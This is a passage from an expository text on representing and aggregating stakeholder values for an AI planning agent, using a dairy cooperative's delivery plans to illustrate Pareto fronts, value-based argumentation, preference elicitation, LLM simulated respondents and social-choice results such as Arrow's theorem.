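The agent can also put off setting priorities. One plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan dominates form the *Pareto front*. Plans A, B and C are all on it. Plan C would dominate a fourth plan that scored (0.4, 0.5, 0.4), because C earns more and is no worse on the other values. The agent could therefore drop the fourth plan without asking anybody.

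A shortlist made by trying many different weights can omit undominated plans. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the results that are best for some set of weights as a subset of the Pareto front. At the dairy, that subset contains only plans A and B. If the developer ran the planner with a thousand different sets of weights and showed the board every plan that won, the board would never see plan C.

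Hayes and colleagues recommend a shortlist of policies for a reservoir that has to supply farms, prevent floods and generate power. The planner computes the shortlist, and a local council or the government chooses from it. If a new council has different priorities, it can switch to another policy without waiting for new calculations. Hayes and colleagues also cite a small piece of evidence that relying on one combined reward can miss better solutions. Engineers controlling a clutch got acceptable results with a single reward, but a later study found better ones by trying several ways of scoring speed and smoothness.

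Shortlists become unwieldy when there are many values. If two plans' scores on three values were unrelated, one plan would dominate the other a quarter of the time. Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis of buying a tank that considers seventeen objectives. With seventeen unrelated scores, the chance would be 1 in 65,536, so nearly every plan would stay on the list. Treating differences below some small amount as unimportant shortens the list.

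Having people choose is also hard to reconcile with an agent that acts without approval. The board could choose a standing policy every few months instead of a plan every week, but it would still be using unwritten priorities. A board that always picked the most profitable plan could then say each time that it had considered everything.

### Priorities among arguments

People who disagree about a plan usually exchange reasons rather than numbers. In *value-based argumentation*, an ordering of values determines which reasons prevail. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) starts from Dung's model, which consists of arguments and attacks between them. In this model, a person can accept a set of arguments if no member attacks another and the set counterattacks every outside argument that attacks a member. Every attack succeeds unless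 something defeats the attacker.

Bench-Capon links each argument to the value it promotes, and describes each *audience* by how it orders the values. An attack can then fail. Argument $x$ defeats argument $y$ for audience $a$ only if $x$ attacks $y$ and the audience doesn't prefer $y$'s value to $x$'s:

$$\text{defeats}_a(x, y) \iff \text{attacks}(x, y) \ \text{and not}\ \big(\text{val}(y) \succ_a \text{val}(x)\big)$$

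Suppose the agent is following plan C and a villager asks for 20 more crates for Village Two, for the sake of access. A farmer objects on grounds of income, because the cooperative would lose 1,000 euros in sales to the chain. The objection defeats the request for an audience that puts income first, but not for one that puts access first.

Then somebody points out that the council will refund the 1,000 euros. Because this is also an argument from income, it defeats the farmer's objection however an audience orders the values, and both audiences accept the request. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it. In his example, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, takes some from Carla's house to save his life. If he compensates her, people can accept what he did whether they rank life or property first.

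Bench-Capon ranks facts above every value to prevent wishful thinking. If the council's fund turns out to be empty, that fact defeats the refund argument for everyone, and the decision on the request again depends on whether income or access ranks higher.

Stakeholders have to give reasons and rank values, much as they already do in meetings. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add 17 questions for testing an argument for an action, including whether the action would have the stated result, whether it would harm another value, and whether another action would serve the same value.

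The method is much weaker on quantities. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model, an action promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it alone, so sending 20 extra crates and sending 60 both count as promoting access. The method also works best with few values. Three values have six possible orderings, but ten have more than 3.6 million, and in the worst case somebody has to check them all to show that an argument is acceptable to everyone. For the dairy, the method seems more useful for explaining and contesting a choice between a few plans than for working out how many crates to send.

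### Decisions that affect later weeks

Each rule so far has compared plans for a single week, but what the dairy stores this week changes what it can deliver next week. Computer scientists usually describe such problems as *Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process gives the probability of every possible next state for each current state, such as the number and age of the crates in the cold store, and each action, such as sending 60 crates to Village One. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, a number for how good the result was. Each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for every week it lies in the future. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of these discounted rewards.

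In a *multi-objective* Markov decision process, the reward is a list of numbers, or *vector*, with one entry for each value:

$$\mathbf{r}_t = (\text{income}_t,\ \text{access}_t,\ \text{rest}_t), \qquad \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ is what policy $\pi$ is expected to achieve on each value. If every week at the dairy were the same and $\gamma$ were 0.9, following plan A forever would give (9, 2, 5), plan B (2, 9, 3) and plan C (5, 5, 4). Alternating between A and B, starting with A, would give about (5.7, 5.3, 4.1), which dominates plan C.

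The vector keeps the values separate, but the agent still needs one of the earlier rules to choose between vectors. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use weights. Standard methods still work with weights, because weighting each week's reward and adding up the results gives the same answer as weighting the final totals. But no weights can represent the priorities of someone who wants plan C every week, so their model will describe her priorities wrongly whatever data it learns from.

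This problem disappears if the agent may choose at random and people care only about long-run averages. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes that with random choices allowed, the achievable vectors form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Random mixtures of plans A and B fill the dent where plan C lies. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the full Pareto front is necessary only if the scoring may be non-linear, nobody has yet fixed the priorities, and the agent must not choose at random. People often object to random choices. A patient wouldn't want a coin toss to decide her treatment, and Village Two may not want its milk supply left to chance.

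Non-linear scoring makes planning harder because a plan's score is no longer the sum of its steps' scores. If the target is (3, 3), a step that yields (0, 3) followed by one that yields (3, 0) meets it exactly, but an agent that scored the steps separately would rate both as failures because each falls 3 short.

### Good averages and bad weeks

When outcomes are uncertain, it matters whether the rule applies to the average outcome or to each outcome separately. Hayes and colleagues write the difference as follows, where $u$ is the scoring rule and $\mathbf{R}$ is the result of one run:

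$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R})]$$

A planner can score a policy's average outcome, or score each possible outcome and average the scores. The two methods give the same result with a weighted sum, but they can favour different policies with a minimum level or a shortfall score. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can arrive late on some days if she is early on others, so her average arrival time matters. The other pays a fine each time he is late, so each journey matters.

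Suppose that the lorry to Village Two breaks down one week in ten under plan B. The worst-served village then gets 75% of its demand in nine weeks and nothing in the tenth, an average of 67.5%. That average is well above a minimum of 35%, but Village Two still has no milk for one week in every ten or so. The villagers are like the commuter who pays a fine, and the farmers are more like the one with the flexible employer, so the dairy could apply its rule for access to single weeks and its rule for income to the monthly average. No agent can rule out breakdowns, so the limit on access should probably allow a small risk, such as one missed delivery a year.

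### A village that comes last every week

Scoring each week separately can also hide unfairness that builds up over time. Suppose a shortage lets the dairy meet 80% of one village's demand and only 40% of the other's each week. The worst-served village gets 40% whichever village the agent favours, so the agent is indifferent and may favour the same one every time. After a year, that village would have averaged 80% and the other 40%, though taking turns would have given both 60%.

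To alternate between villages, the agent has to remember what each one has received. Roijers and colleagues show that when the score is the smallest of several totals, a policy that also uses past rewards can do better than one that uses only the current state. The dairy can add a running total for each village to the state.

It also needs a rule that prefers the more even result, such as *Lorenz dominance*, which sorts each option's results from worst to best and compares their running totals. Favouring one village gives results of 0.4 and 0.8, so the totals are (0.4, 1.2). Taking turns gives 0.6 and 0.6, so the totals are (0.6, 1.2). Taking turns dominates because its first total is higher and its second is equal. The rule assumes that a smaller gap is always better when the sum is the same, which Roijers and colleagues call a strong assumption. It is plausible for two villages with similar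 needs, but less so for income, access and rest, since a value such as income can't be treated unfairly.

A running total isn't enough, because an agent could equalize the totals by giving each village nothing in alternate weeks. The dairy would also need a weekly minimum for each village.

All this requires separate records for each village. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic system that treats pollution in a city as a single objective until somebody sees on a map that levels are high around a school. The designers should then split the objective in two, one for the city and one for sensitive places. The dairy could split access in the same way.

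### Values that affect one another

A weighted sum assumes that the worth of more access doesn't depend on how much income or rest there is. Karanik and colleagues drop this assumption. Their method, according to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, combines the importance an agent gives to each value with a theory of how values interact, in particular Schwartz's circle of compatible and conflicting values. Morgan and Wyner write that the method lets related values strengthen or weaken each other's effect on a decision. They consider it closer to Schwartz's idea than the many systems that borrow a few of his ten values and ignore the relations between them.

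A simple illustration, which isn't Karanik and colleagues' formula, adds a bonus when a plan serves two values well, such as 0.6 × income × access. With the weights used above, plan A's total rises to 0.608, plan B's to 0.618 and plan C's to 0.620, so the compromise now ranks first. But somebody has to justify the 0.6. Three values form three pairs and ten values form 45, and few people could say how strongly each pair interacts. Taking the interactions from Schwartz's theory avoids having to ask them, but the theory may not describe how values interact in milk deliveries.

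Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, show that whether two values conflict can depend on the situation. A shopper who cares about both frugality and quality has to choose between a flimsy table for 100 dollars and a sturdy one for 200. If the shop takes half off the sturdy table, the conflict disappears. Values conflict *inherently* only if no action in any situation can serve both, as with a free market and a regulated one. By this standard, the dairy's conflict between income and access isn't inherent. It arises because the villages pay cost price, and a subsidy of 50 euros a crate would end it. It therefore seems safer to work out how values interact from the available plans than from a general list.

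Priorities can also depend on circumstances. The dairy might use a weighted sum in normal weeks and put access first when snow closes the road to the next town. It should then define "snow closes the road" as carefully as any other measure, because whoever decides that the road is closed also decides which priorities apply.

### Choosing a representation

The cooperative can combine these methods, for example by setting a weekly minimum for each village and using weights above it.

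| Situation | Suitable representation | Signs that it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gains on one value can make up for losses on another at a steady rate | Weighted sum | Tiny changes in the weights swing the plan between extremes, and a compromise that people like never comes up |
| One value really does come first, whatever the cost to the others | Strict ordering | The agent gives up a great deal for one more crate, and the lower values never affect a decision |
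| People need a certain amount of something | Minimum levels | No plan qualifies in a bad week, or an otherwise excellent plan fails by a hair |
| People want balance and can agree on targets | Largest shortfall | Arguments about priorities turn into arguments about targets, and large improvements barely change the score |
| People can compare real plans but can't state their priorities | Undominated plans and a human choice | The list is too long to read, or the same value wins every time without anyone defending it |
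| People need to explain or contest a choice between a few options | Value-based argumentation | The dispute is about how much, not whether |
| Today's decision changes what is possible later | Vector rewards, with one of the rules above | Averages look good while one village goes without milk or always comes last |
| The worth of one value depends on another or on circumstances | Interaction terms, or separate priorities for each situation | Nobody can say where the extra numbers came from, or every week becomes an emergency |

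## Estimating what each stakeholder gives priority to

A farmer, a packer and a villager can agree that income, access and rest all matter and still want different plans. To choose between the plans, the cooperative has to find out how much weight each person gives each value.

Computer scientists call the wider task *value inference*. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. *Identification* means finding out which values are relevant, as the dairy did in its interviews. *Estimation* means working out how each person prioritises those values, and *aggregation* means combining the results for a joint decision. A mistake in identification carries over into estimation. If nobody had identified rest as a value, a packer who preferred plan A to plan B would seem to care a lot about the farmers' profits.

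### Questionnaires, rankings and points

The simplest method is to ask people how important each value is on a scale from 1 to 7. Most people think all three matter, and the scale lets them rate every value highly without giving anything up, so even honest ratings bunch together. Suppose a villager gives access a 7, and income and rest a 6 each. Dividing by the total of 19 turns her ratings into weights of about 0.37 for access and 0.32 for each of the others. With those weights, the agent picks plan A, and Village Two gets no milk.

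Liscio and colleagues object that questionnaire answers are often incomplete and hypothetical, and don't match how people act. A general questionnaire also misses how priorities change with the situation. For example, someone who usually puts freedom before safety may do the opposite in a pandemic.

Ranking the values makes people choose between them, but it doesn't record how much more one matters than another. A villager who ranks access first might give it a weight of 0.37, which leads to plan A, or 0.8, which leads to plan B.

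Stakeholders can give weights directly by dividing 100 points among the values, but they may have different scales in mind. A packer who thinks only of the three plans, where rest varies by just 0.2, may give rest few points, while another who imagines going from all night shifts to none may give it many. The interviewer should therefore state both ends of each scale, such as none of the villages' milk and all of it.

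People can also exaggerate. A villager who knows how the cooperative will use her answers has a reason to give all 100 points to access.

### Choices between pairs of plans

A choice between two plans is easier to make, and it still says something about the weights. Suppose a villager prefers plan C to plan A. If a weighted sum describes her priorities, then

$$0.5\,w_{\text{income}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{access}} + 0.4\,w_{\text{rest}} > 0.9\,w_{\text{income}} + 0.2\,w_{\text{access}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{rest}}$$

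Because the weights add up to 1, this simplifies to

$$w_{\text{access}} > 0.25 + 0.75\,w_{\text{income}}$$

Access must have more than a quarter of the total weight, and the minimum is higher if income has any weight. This one answer rules out equal weights, the weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 used earlier, and about 68% of all possible combinations.

Asking whether she prefers plan B or plan C wouldn't narrow the weights. No weights can put plan C first, so any that rank C above A must also rank B above C. It is still worth asking once as a check, because if she prefers C to B, a weighted sum can't represent her priorities.

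The best question for narrowing the weights is one whose possible answers split the remaining combinations in half. Imagine a plan D that sends the villages 140 crates, earns 4,000 euros and leaves only one shift in ten free of overtime and night work. Its scores are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Compared with plan C, it gains 0.2 on access and loses 0.3 on both income and rest, so she prefers it only if

$$0.2\,w_{\text{access}} > 0.3\,(1 - w_{\text{access}}), \quad \text{or} \quad w_{\text{access}} > 0.6$$

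Either answer removes about half of the remaining possibilities. The dairy would never run plan D, because plan B earns the same and is better for both access and rest, so a team that asked only about plans it might use would not ask this question.

People also make mistakes and change their minds, so it is risky to exclude weights on the strength of one answer. A *logistic choice model* treats each answer as evidence instead:

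$$P(\text{C over A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[T(C) - T(A)]}}$$

Here $T$ is a plan's total score under a person's weights, and $\beta$ describes how consistently she chooses the plan with the higher total. If $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random. If $\beta$ is 10 and her weights for income, access and rest are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, plan C scores 0.49 and plan A scores 0.30, so she chooses C 87% of the time. Someone with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would choose C only 12% of the time. Choosing C is therefore about seven times as likely under the first set of weights as under the second, but seeing someone choose C doesn't rule out either set.

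Software learns the weights by searching for those that make all the recorded answers most probable. This works badly with very few answers. After the single choice of C over A, the best fit puts all the weight on access, because that makes C's lead over A as large as possible.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of this kind to the choices of 388 Swiss rail travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. They assumed that travellers cared about time, cost and comfort. One set of weights for everybody matched 81% of the average traveller's choices, and separate weights for three groups matched 84.5%. About 262 travellers put comfort first, 88 time and 38 cost. The software didn't use the purpose of the trip to form the groups, but the group that put time first had more than twice the average share of business trips, which suggests that the groups reflect real differences.

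The large comfort group is less convincing. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where each route had one advantage, they let the model determine which was more comfortable. The paper suggests that this freedom may explain why almost all the weight went to comfort when the model used a single set of weights.

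### Firefighters and a road network

The dairy's agent needs priorities for sequences of decisions, such as a month of deliveries. In a 2026 study of individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn groundings and value weights for such sequences in two stages.

The first stage uses *preference-based reinforcement learning* to learn the groundings. Experts compare two sequences on one value at a time and rate how much better one is from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie. A neural network gives each step a reward, and the sum of the rewards is the sequence's score. Training adjusts the network until the logistic formula, applied to these scores, reproduces the experts' numbers. The size of each difference matters because the second stage has to trade one value against another. The paper proves that the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant if the experts' numbers are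 exact, training reproduces them perfectly, and a chain of comparisons links all the sequences. This constant doesn't affect the ranking.

The second stage uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. The software starts with a guess at the weights and calculates how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares how often that agent and the observed one would take each action in each situation, then adjusts the weights and repeats until the frequencies match.

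The researchers tested both stages in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many people as possible, even at great risk). This simulation has 1,200 possible states, and the researchers generated 10,000 comparisons for training. In the second, which used 7,000 comparisons, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network. The researchers ran each experiment ten times, with simulated agents whose true weights they knew.

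| Average result over ten runs | Firefighters | Road network |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned groundings and true weights | 98.7% to 99.5% | 100% |
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned groundings and learned weights | 99.2% to 99.6% | 95.0% to 99.8% |
| Largest error in any learned weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |

On the road network, the software reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but got some of their weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The software estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 respectively. Faster roads tended to save fuel, so caring about fuel explained some of the same routes as caring about time. The error is harmless as long as faster roads save fuel. If a new road were fast but took a lot of fuel to drive, a planner with the learned weights might avoid it to save fuel that this driver didn't care about.

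Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on real sequences of decisions, and that comparisons by human experts are scarce. At a minute each, 10,000 comparisons would take one person more than four working weeks. The method assumes a shared grounding, which may not hold in a multicultural society. It also assumes that fixed weights describe people's priorities, and that people consider goals other than values only to break ties. If the data are biased, the method could link a value to the wrong features. A fixed dataset also won't reflect later changes in people's values, and records of their behavior may need privacy protection.

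Another reason for caution is that the simulated agents were designed to follow weighted sums. In the second stage, the researchers also gave the software each agent's complete policy, whereas a real observer would see only a sample of the agent's behaviour. The results show that the method can usually recover priorities that fit its assumptions, but they do not show whether people's priorities fit those assumptions.

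A follow-up by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, also uses simulations. Its software requests comparisons while it learns and groups people with similar priorities. Requesting comparisons during learning could reduce the number needed, much as the question about plan D makes several weaker ones unnecessary.

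### What behaviour leaves open

Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even if an observer sees all of it. If the dairy's manager always picks plan A, any weights that rank A first fit her choices, and the observer can't tell whether she prefers B or C. A reward function that gives every plan the same score also fits, because it makes every choice equally good.

An observer must also assume something about how well people choose. A villager who stops going to the shop may not care about milk, or she may wrongly believe the shop has none. Liscio and colleagues cite the criticism that it isn't feasible to estimate people's rationality and their preferences from behaviour at the same time. The logistic model also has this problem. A person who picks each of two plans half the time may value them equally, or may strongly prefer one but answer carelessly.

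As with bids for milk, what people buy depends partly on what they can afford. Among the Swiss travellers, the group that put cost first had household incomes about 9% below average, and the group that put time first had incomes about 10% above. In the model, the first group counts as valuing low cost, but some of its members might have paid for a faster train if they'd had the money. Similarly, a poor family that buys less milk when the village shop raises its price may value access as much as a richer family that keeps buying.

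The cooperative can partly avoid this by asking villagers to choose between delivery plans with the same shop price and comparing households with similar incomes. Behaviour is more useful for checking what people say. For example, if the manager says she puts the villages first but has chosen the most profitable plan every week for a year, the researcher should ask her why.

### Written reasons

Asking people to explain their choices can reveal why a farmer and a packer both prefer plan A. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, using a consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six energy policies, and 876 explained at least one choice. Annotators had marked the values in the explanations, and the study used the five most common: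 cost-effectiveness, nature, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

To estimate priorities from the points alone, the researchers counted a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 explanations for that policy mentioned it. They then scored each value for each person by adding up the points that person gave to the policies it was relevant to. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it always came first or tied for first, however a person divided their points.

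The researchers also tried methods that gave more importance to the values people mentioned. To compare the methods, two evaluators read people's answers and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the best method, which combined points and reasons, matched them 2.64 times as often as the method based on points alone. Counting how often people mentioned each value did almost as well. But the evaluators agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both judged, so it was often unclear from the answers which value came first. Liscio and colleagues write that the most effective check would be to ask the participants.

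Counting mentions also treats silence as a lack of interest. Villagers may not mention that children need milk because they think it is obvious, and people who find writing hard will give fewer reasons. At the dairy, the researcher could read each person's estimated priorities back to them and ask what is wrong or missing.

### Group discussion

Some people only work out their priorities when they have to explain them to someone who disagrees. Liscio and colleagues therefore want estimation to include self-reflection and discussion. In their example, software estimates that a participant, Amber, has different priorities from the wider group. It asks her why she supported a particular proposal and shows her which values it found in her arguments. She can then correct the estimate or reconsider her priorities.

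At the dairy, villagers who had never met the night packers might give rest more weight after hearing about the packers' shifts. They might also do so under pressure from confident speakers, who can dominate a meeting. Online discussion doesn't solve this, as Liscio and colleagues note that it is often poor without a moderator because people become polarised or feel excluded. The researcher could ask everyone for their weights in private before and after the meeting, then ask anyone whose weights changed what persuaded them.

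### Language models as stand-ins

Interviews and meetings take time, so some companies now sell simulated respondents, which are language models that answer as if they were particular people. Early results were encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a 2023 paper in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey and reported correlations of 0.90 to 0.94.

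Later tests have been less favourable. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested *digital twins*, language models that are each given one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, the twins and the people they imitated answered the same questions. On average, the twins' answers were off by 25% of the scale's length, compared with 37% for random answers. Twins given only 14 basic facts, such as age, sex and income, did just as well on this measure. The full twins captured differences between people somewhat better, but the correlation between their answers and the real ones still averaged only 0.20.

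The twins' group averages weren't very accurate either. Peng and colleagues calculated that the typical error was about as large as in a survey of ten people. So for many questions about what villagers think on average, the dairy might do as well by asking ten villagers.

Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, tested models on a task closer to the dairy's, the *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, as the dairy's plans do. They repeated six published studies with simulated respondents matched to the original participants. The models often came close to estimating the overall popularity of individual features, and sometimes got the direction of an effect right. They did poorly on combinations of features, individual choices, the size of effects and differences between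 groups. Results also varied from one model to another.

For that study, the researchers chose five affordable models from 2024 and 2025, so the best current models may do better. But the models may have seen the published results in training, which would make their performance look better than it was. The title of a 74-country study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), calls simulated responses "weak proxies for human economic preferences".

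These weaknesses matter most for small groups with unusual circumstances. A model given only the information that someone is 60 and lives in the country will probably produce a typical answer for such a person, which may not fit someone in a village whose only shop has run out of milk. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which develops a method for simulating surveys, warns that synthetic responses may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

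Language models could still support the interviews by drafting questions, sorting written reasons for a person to check, or pointing out where someone's reasons and choices seem to conflict. But villagers should answer the questions themselves, because a simulated villager can't report a missed milk delivery.

### The weights at the dairy

Suppose the researcher uses several of these methods. She asks people to choose between pairs of plans and give their reasons, holds a meeting, and then has everyone divide 100 points in private. She arrives at the following weights for each group.

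| Group | Income | Access | Rest | Order of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members (the farmers) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A, C, B |
| Villagers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | B, C, A |
| Staff | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | A, C, B |

These are typical weights, and people within a group will differ, so the researcher should keep the individual answers.

The order of the plans doesn't depend on the exact weights. If income and rest share the remaining weight equally, the villagers prefer plan B to plan A as long as access has a weight above about 0.39. The staff prefer A to B whenever they weight income and access equally and give some weight to rest. Better estimates are therefore unlikely to make the three groups agree on a first choice.

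## Combining the value systems of different stakeholders

The farmers and the dairy staff want plan A and the villagers want plan B, but the planning agent can carry out only one plan a week. The cooperative can aggregate their value systems by combining the groups' weights into one set and scoring the plans with it. Alternatively, each group can score the plans with its own weights, and the cooperative can then combine the scores. The two approaches can lead to different plans.

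### Adding scores, protecting the worst-off and counting votes

Under the members' weights, plan A scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.68. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| Plan | Members | Villagers | Staff | Total | Lowest score | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 1.50 | 0.30 | **2** |
| B | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.40 | **1.53** | 0.36 | 1 |
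| C | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 1.41 | **0.44** | 0 |

The utilitarian approach adds the scores, so one group's gain can make up for another's loss. It selects plan B. Compared with plan A, plan B scores 0.47 higher for the villagers, 0.32 lower for the members and 0.12 lower for the staff, so its total is only 0.03 higher.

Plan C wins if we choose the plan whose worst-off group does best. The very cautious person behind the veil of ignorance chose plan B, but she was comparing only the two villages' milk. When the members and staff also count, the members are the worst-off group under plan B. If we count first choices instead, plan A wins.

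If the cooperative had never given the villagers standing, the totals for A, B and C would be 1.20, 0.76 and 0.92, the lowest scores would be 0.52, 0.36 and 0.44, and both remaining groups would put A first. All three rules would select plan A, as would any rule that respects unanimous opinion, because the members and the staff rank the plans in the same order. At this dairy, who has standing affects the result more than which voting rule is used, so a manager could hold a fair vote and still determine its result by choosing which groups to include.

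The totals also depend on how the cooperative divides people into groups, since each group counts once here, whatever its size. If drivers and packers counted as separate groups with the same weights, plan A would have the higher total, 2.02 to 1.93. If the two villages counted separately instead, plan B would, by 2.30 to 1.80. Neither change affects the lowest scores.

### Combining the weights

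The mean of the three groups' weights is 0.3 for income, 0.4 for access and 0.3 for rest, the same weights as in earlier examples. Plan B scores highest with these weights, just as it does when the groups' scores are added up, because a plan's weighted sum under the average weights equals the average of the groups' scores for it.

The median, or middle, weight is 0.2 for every value, so each weight becomes one third when they are rescaled to add up to 1. Plan A then scores 0.53, and the other two plans score 0.47 each. The villagers' weight of 0.8 for access has no effect because the other two groups both gave it 0.2.

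No weights put plan C first, so combining weights can never select it. A cooperative that combines weights therefore excludes the best plan for the worst-off group before anyone discusses it. Combining weights also requires everyone to share the same groundings, whereas combining judgements doesn't. If only the villagers measured access by the worst-served village, their scores for A, B and C would be 0.14, 0.65 and 0.49, and plans B and C would tie for the highest total at 1.41.

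Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, treat the mean and the median as two settings of one formula. Applied to the dairy's weights, it looks for the consensus weights $c_j$ that minimise

$$U_p = \left[\sum_i s_i \sum_j |w_{ij} - c_j|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that group $i$ gives to value $j$, and $s_i$ is the group's influence. The exponent $p \geq 1$ controls how much large disagreements count compared with small ones. This is an $\ell_p$-regression problem, which software can solve for any such $p$. The paper's own version compares values two at a time and runs the calculation twice, first to combine people's views on how far each action serves each value, and then to combine their priorities.

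With $p = 1$, the formula minimises total disagreement and gives the median, which follows the majority. Lera-Leri and colleagues call this utilitarian. With $p = 2$, large disagreements count for more, and the result is the mean, weighted by influence. As $p$ grows, only the largest disagreement matters, which they call egalitarian. Each weight then approaches the midpoint between the highest and lowest answers, and differences in influence no longer affect the result.

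These labels describe distances between opinions, not people's welfare. At the dairy, the ordinary utilitarian rule of adding up the scores corresponds to $p = 2$ and selects plan B, while $p = 1$ selects plan A. For very large $p$, the weights are about 0.29, 0.42 and 0.29, which select plan B, even though plan C is best for the worst-off group. The egalitarian setting protects the group with the most unusual weights, which may not be the group the plan hurts most.

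The result can also depend on how the weights are made to add up to 1. If the software searches only for weights that add up to 1, instead of rescaling the medians afterwards, $p = 1$ has many equally good solutions. These include the members' own weights, which select plan A, and the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which select plan B.

Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate the method with survey answers from 34 European countries, using two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. The priority of religiosity over permissiveness runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning indifference. With $p = 1$, the consensus was 0.504 when all countries had equal influence and 0.444 when influence followed population. With the egalitarian setting, it was 0.580 under both weightings, the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22. Any answers between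 those two from the other 32 countries would have produced the same consensus.

When countries were weighted by population, the consensus slightly approved of adoption by homosexual couples with $p = 1$ and disapproved with the egalitarian setting. The choice of $p$ therefore determined the consensus position on a moral question that divided the 34 countries. The paper presents the example as an illustration, not as an account of European values, and advises decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with $p$ before choosing a value. A 2024 journal article, *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, extends the method to estimate individual value systems as well as combine them.

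### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that combine two or more people's rankings of three or more plans into one collective ranking. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the result must be complete and consistent, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, A ranks above C. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must place A above B. The collective order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two plans. Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

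Most voting rules violate the last condition, which economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The *Borda rule*, for example, gives a plan one point for every plan that a voter ranks below it. At the dairy, plan A gets 4 points, plan C 3 and plan B 2. Suppose the agent adds two near-copies of plan C, each slightly worse for everybody. C then wins with 9 points to A's 8, although nobody has changed their mind about A or C. Removing dominated plans before the vote would prevent this, but it would not eliminate near-copies that are slightly better on one value and slightly worse on another, which a planner can also produce.

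Giving up a condition makes many rules possible, and they can produce very different results from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda rule elects C. *Instant runoff*, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. *Ranked pairs*, which accepts pairwise majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would create a cycle, elects B.

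Scores are another way to avoid Arrow's result because they record how strongly people feel. If the scales have fixed ends, adding the scores gives a consistent ranking, and the order of plans A and B doesn't depend on plan C. But a point has to represent the same strength of feeling for everyone. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that scores don't avoid Arrow's result if they can't be compared between people.

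The dairy's totals depend on such a comparison. If the cooperative stretched each group's scores so that the group's worst plan got 0 and its best got 1, the staff's small preference for A over B would count as much as the villagers' large preference for B over A. The totals would become 2.00 for A, 1.00 for B and 1.11 for C, so plan A would win. The unstretched scores look more reasonable, but because everyone's weights add up to 1, they also rest on the assumption that a farmer and a villager have the same amount at stake overall, even if one of them could easily do without the plan.

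### Exaggerated answers

Stakeholders who know the rule can also misreport their views to get a result they prefer. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule uses rankings to pick a single winner without chance, and three or more options can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting. Gibbard's proof also covers scores, so using scores instead of rankings avoids Arrow's theorem but not this one.

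At the dairy, plan B wins if everyone answers honestly, but the members could make plan A win by 0.04 by moving just five of their 100 points from access to income. If the villagers responded by giving all their points to access, and the members gave all theirs to income, plan A would still win by 1.62 to 1.50.

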